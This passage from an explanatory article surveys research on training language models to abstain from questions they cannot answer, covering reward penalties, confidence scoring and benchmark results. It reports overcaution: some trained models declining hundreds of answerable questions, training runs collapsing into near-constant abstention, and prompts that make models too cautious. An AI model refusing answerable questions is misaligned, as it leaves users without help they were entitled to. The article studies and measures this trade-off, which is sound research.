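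Average accuracy alone doesn't determine whether a model collapses, however. In the *TruthRL* tests, Qwen was right on about a quarter of the questions it answered from memory, well below the 50% that its reward required, yet it didn't collapse. A model that can tell which questions it is likely to get wrong can abstain on those and answer the rest. That may be easier for trivia, where some subjects are plainly obscure, than for word problems that all look alike.

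Adding unanswerable questions to the training set would bring κ back, because "I don't know" would be the right response to those questions, and training on them would also make the model more likely to abstain on solvable ones. Bottman and Oblomkov did not train on such a mixture, but the prediction fits the larger loss of accuracy that Shi and colleagues found when half of their training problems were unanswerable.

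### Pay generously, then cut

The run with a penalty of 2.93 was over the limit, but the model kept answering because its accuracy on the training problems it answered passed 75% within 40 steps. The title refers to a race because a model gets better at the task by attempting problems, and it has to improve enough for attempts to earn more reward than abstaining before it stops making them.

To test this, Bottman and Oblomkov used logic puzzles in which the model decides whether a statement follows from given facts and rules. They set the reward for honest attempts slightly too low, with *pr*/*b* at 0.95. In four runs, a checker rewarded only valid attempts. In another four, a lottery gave out the same average reward at random, so improving did not raise the model's reward. Honesty fell at first in all eight runs. It then recovered to between 68% and 85% in the checked runs, as their success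 rate rose from 0.77 to about 0.87, but collapsed in every lottery run.

This suggests training at a generous reward rate, where *pr*/*b* is above 1, until the success rate is high enough for the stricter target rate too, and then lowering the reward to that target. On harder puzzles, rewarding only valid proofs in a first phase raised the success rate from 0.66 to 0.77. After the switch to the strict rate, three runs stayed at least 67% honest throughout and ended at 78–82%. Three runs that started at the strict rate fell to 4–15% honest and ended at 20–47%.

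For abstention, the equivalent would be a penalty that starts mild and rises with the model's accuracy. No run in this paper used one, but the GSM8K results suggest how high it could go. With the mildest penalty, accuracy on answered problems reached 0.79, which would support a penalty of about 0.79/0.21 = 3.8 instead of 2.34. That is still well below the penalty of 9 needed for 90% confidence.

Models also seem to learn caution faster than they learn to answer correctly, which is another reason to start with a mild penalty. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, found that wrong answers to trivia questions dropped steeply in the first 40 steps of training, while accuracy began to rise substantially only later. A penalty suited to the finished model may be too harsh for the model at step 20. According to Bottman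 and Oblomkov, *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by separating an exploration stage from the stage that calibrates abstention, after finding that models trained with a fixed ternary reward began abstaining too often early on and kept doing so.

The usual form of GRPO divides each advantage by the group's standard deviation, which can erase the difference between a small and a large penalty. Suppose seven of eight responses abstain and one answers. If the answer is right, its advantage is +2.65. If it is wrong, its advantage is −2.65, whether the penalty is 1 or 9. Once most responses are abstentions, a penalty of 9, meant to set the confidence threshold for answering at 90%, therefore acts like a penalty of 1, which sets it at 50%. Bottman and Oblomkov, who credit this result to Che, Yuan and colleagues, left out the division in their runs, so their thresholds may not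 hold under standard GRPO.

### Rewarding stated confidence

Another option is to have the model answer every question and reward it for stating an accurate confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) do this in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, with a method known as RLCR. According to Bottman and Oblomkov, it adds a Brier score, the squared gap between stated confidence and outcome, to the reward for correctness. In its plainest form, the reward for an answer with stated confidence *q* is

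*r* = *y* − (*q* − *y*)², where *y* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong

If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, a model that states 100% confidence scores 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average, while one that states 60% scores 0.6 − 0.24 = 0.36, the highest average possible for that answer. For an answer with probability *p* of being right, the highest average score is *p*², so the model also gains from choosing the answer most likely to be right.

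This keeps the model from always answering "I don't know", because no response guarantees a reward, and it lets whoever deploys the model choose the confidence threshold later. For the question about the dog's dose, the best policy under this reward is to give some dose and state 0% confidence, which would warn the owner but not tell her what information is missing.

### Three models trained to abstain

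Thakur and colleagues tested how well such training carries over to DECLINECRAFT, their set of Minecraft questions. Two models, Trust-Align 3B and 7B, had been trained to answer only from supplied documents, using pairs of better and worse responses. The third, Abstain-R1 3B, had been trained by reinforcement learning to say "I don't know" and state what is missing. All of them received five passages with each question. The attempt rates for the two original models are estimates based on their accuracy figures.

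| Model | Abstention recall | Attempt rate | Accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 35.7% | about 98% | 49.1% |
| Trust-Align 3B | 89.3% | 43.6% | 22.7% |
| Abstain-R1 3B | 87.7% | 73.1% | 44.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 57.0% | about 96% | 57.9% |
| Trust-Align 7B | 89.7% | 42.7% | 24.5% |

Trust-Align 3B declined 395 of the 700 answerable questions. Its parent model averaged 43.2% on those 395, so the training lost the equivalent of about 170 correct answers. On the questions it attempted, its accuracy was 52.2%, compared with 50.3% for the parent, and the 7B version did slightly worse than its parent. If the models had been declining the questions they were likely to get wrong, their accuracy on attempted questions would have risen a lot, as it did in *TruthRL*.

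The test is somewhat unfair to Trust-Align, which learned to abstain whenever the documents don't state the answer. DECLINECRAFT also accepts answers from memory, and the search supplied the relevant passage for only 91% of the answerable questions. This can explain some of the refusals, but far fewer than 395.

Abstain-R1 did much better, but most of the improvement came from its prompt. When Thakur and colleagues gave the same prompt to the untrained parent model, its recall rose from 35.7% to 75.7% and its attempt rate fell to 75.9%. Training then added 12 points of recall and lowered the attempt rate by about 3 more points.

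Thakur and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning moves models along the trade-off between abstaining and answering without improving it. That seems right for Trust-Align, but it is harsh on Abstain-R1, because the best trade-offs in the comparison came from other models, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash. Abstain-R1 made a good trade-off relative to its parent model with the same prompt, even though its training included no supplied documents.

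### A paper that found no cost

Wang and colleagues reach a much happier conclusion, that training a model to refuse unanswerable questions "does not negatively impact its performance on other tasks". Their reward for short questions was 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for a refusal, 0 for a wrong answer and −0.2 for a badly formatted one. A quarter of the mathematics problems were unanswerable, and the training also included trivia and long-form questions. These are the results for the version of the method they preferred:

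| | MiMo-7B-RL | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals on unanswerable mathematics (SUM) | 40.6% → 84.4% | 5.5% → 74.2% |
| TriviaQA, correct | 36.5% → 45.9% | 33.7% → 45.4% |
| TriviaQA, wrong | 61.5% → 27.9% | 65.9% → 28.9% |
| AIME 2024, correct | 49.2% → 65.0% | 62.5% → 62.5% |
| AIME 2025, correct | 39.2% → 52.5% | 50.0% → 47.5% |

The TriviaQA result is a success, with more correct answers and less than half as many wrong ones. The claim that the training has no downside is harder to accept. In another version of the training, Qwen3-4B lost about 7 points on each AIME competition. The paper calls this a notable decline and suggests that the training data were of lower quality than Qwen's original data. Chance could also explain the drop, since each competition has only 30 problems.

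Several differences could explain why this paper's results differ from those of DECLINECRAFT. The most important is probably the baseline. Wang and colleagues compared each trained model with the model they started from, but reinforcement learning raises accuracy for reasons unrelated to refusal, which can hide a loss of accuracy from rewarding refusals. *TruthRL* gives an example: on one benchmark, the accuracy of Llama with documents rose from 48.8% to 56.6% under the ternary reward, but to 60.3% under the binary reward. Wang and colleagues report no run without the reward for refusals.

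Their reward was also lenient, giving a refusal a tenth as much as a correct answer. On an answerable question, refusing therefore earns more than answering only when the chance of being right is below 10%. This training does little to push a model towards refusing questions it could answer, whereas Trust-Align trained models to abstain whenever the documents lacked the answer, even if the model knew it.

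The tests may also have missed some of the harm. Wang and colleagues measured refusals only on the unanswerable halves of their two test sets, so a model that had started to refuse the matching answerable questions would have scored just as well.

Finally, the refusals depended on the prompt. In a separate experiment, only half of the training prompts told the model to say "I don't know" when a question was unanswerable. When the test prompts left out this instruction, the model refused none of the unanswerable questions. Refusals that depend on the instruction will do little harm to other tasks, but they won't help users who leave it out.

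### The cheap alternative

The simplest remedy is to change only the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer places before the user's message. In AbstentionBench, Kirichenko and colleagues found that a carefully written system prompt made models abstain more often, but concluded that it did not fix the models' inability to reason about uncertainty. That conclusion may be too pessimistic for questions with missing conditions, since models also noticed more gaps when Gu and colleagues instructed them to check for missing information.

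A developer can try a prompt with almost no effort and withdraw it if it does harm. But a prompt can make models too cautious, as Moon's one-line instruction and the prompt for coding agents did.

Even after training, a model may still need a prompt that tells it to abstain. Wang and colleagues found that their own model stopped refusing when the prompt left out this instruction, and they advised developers to put an explicit line about saying "I don't know" in the system prompt.
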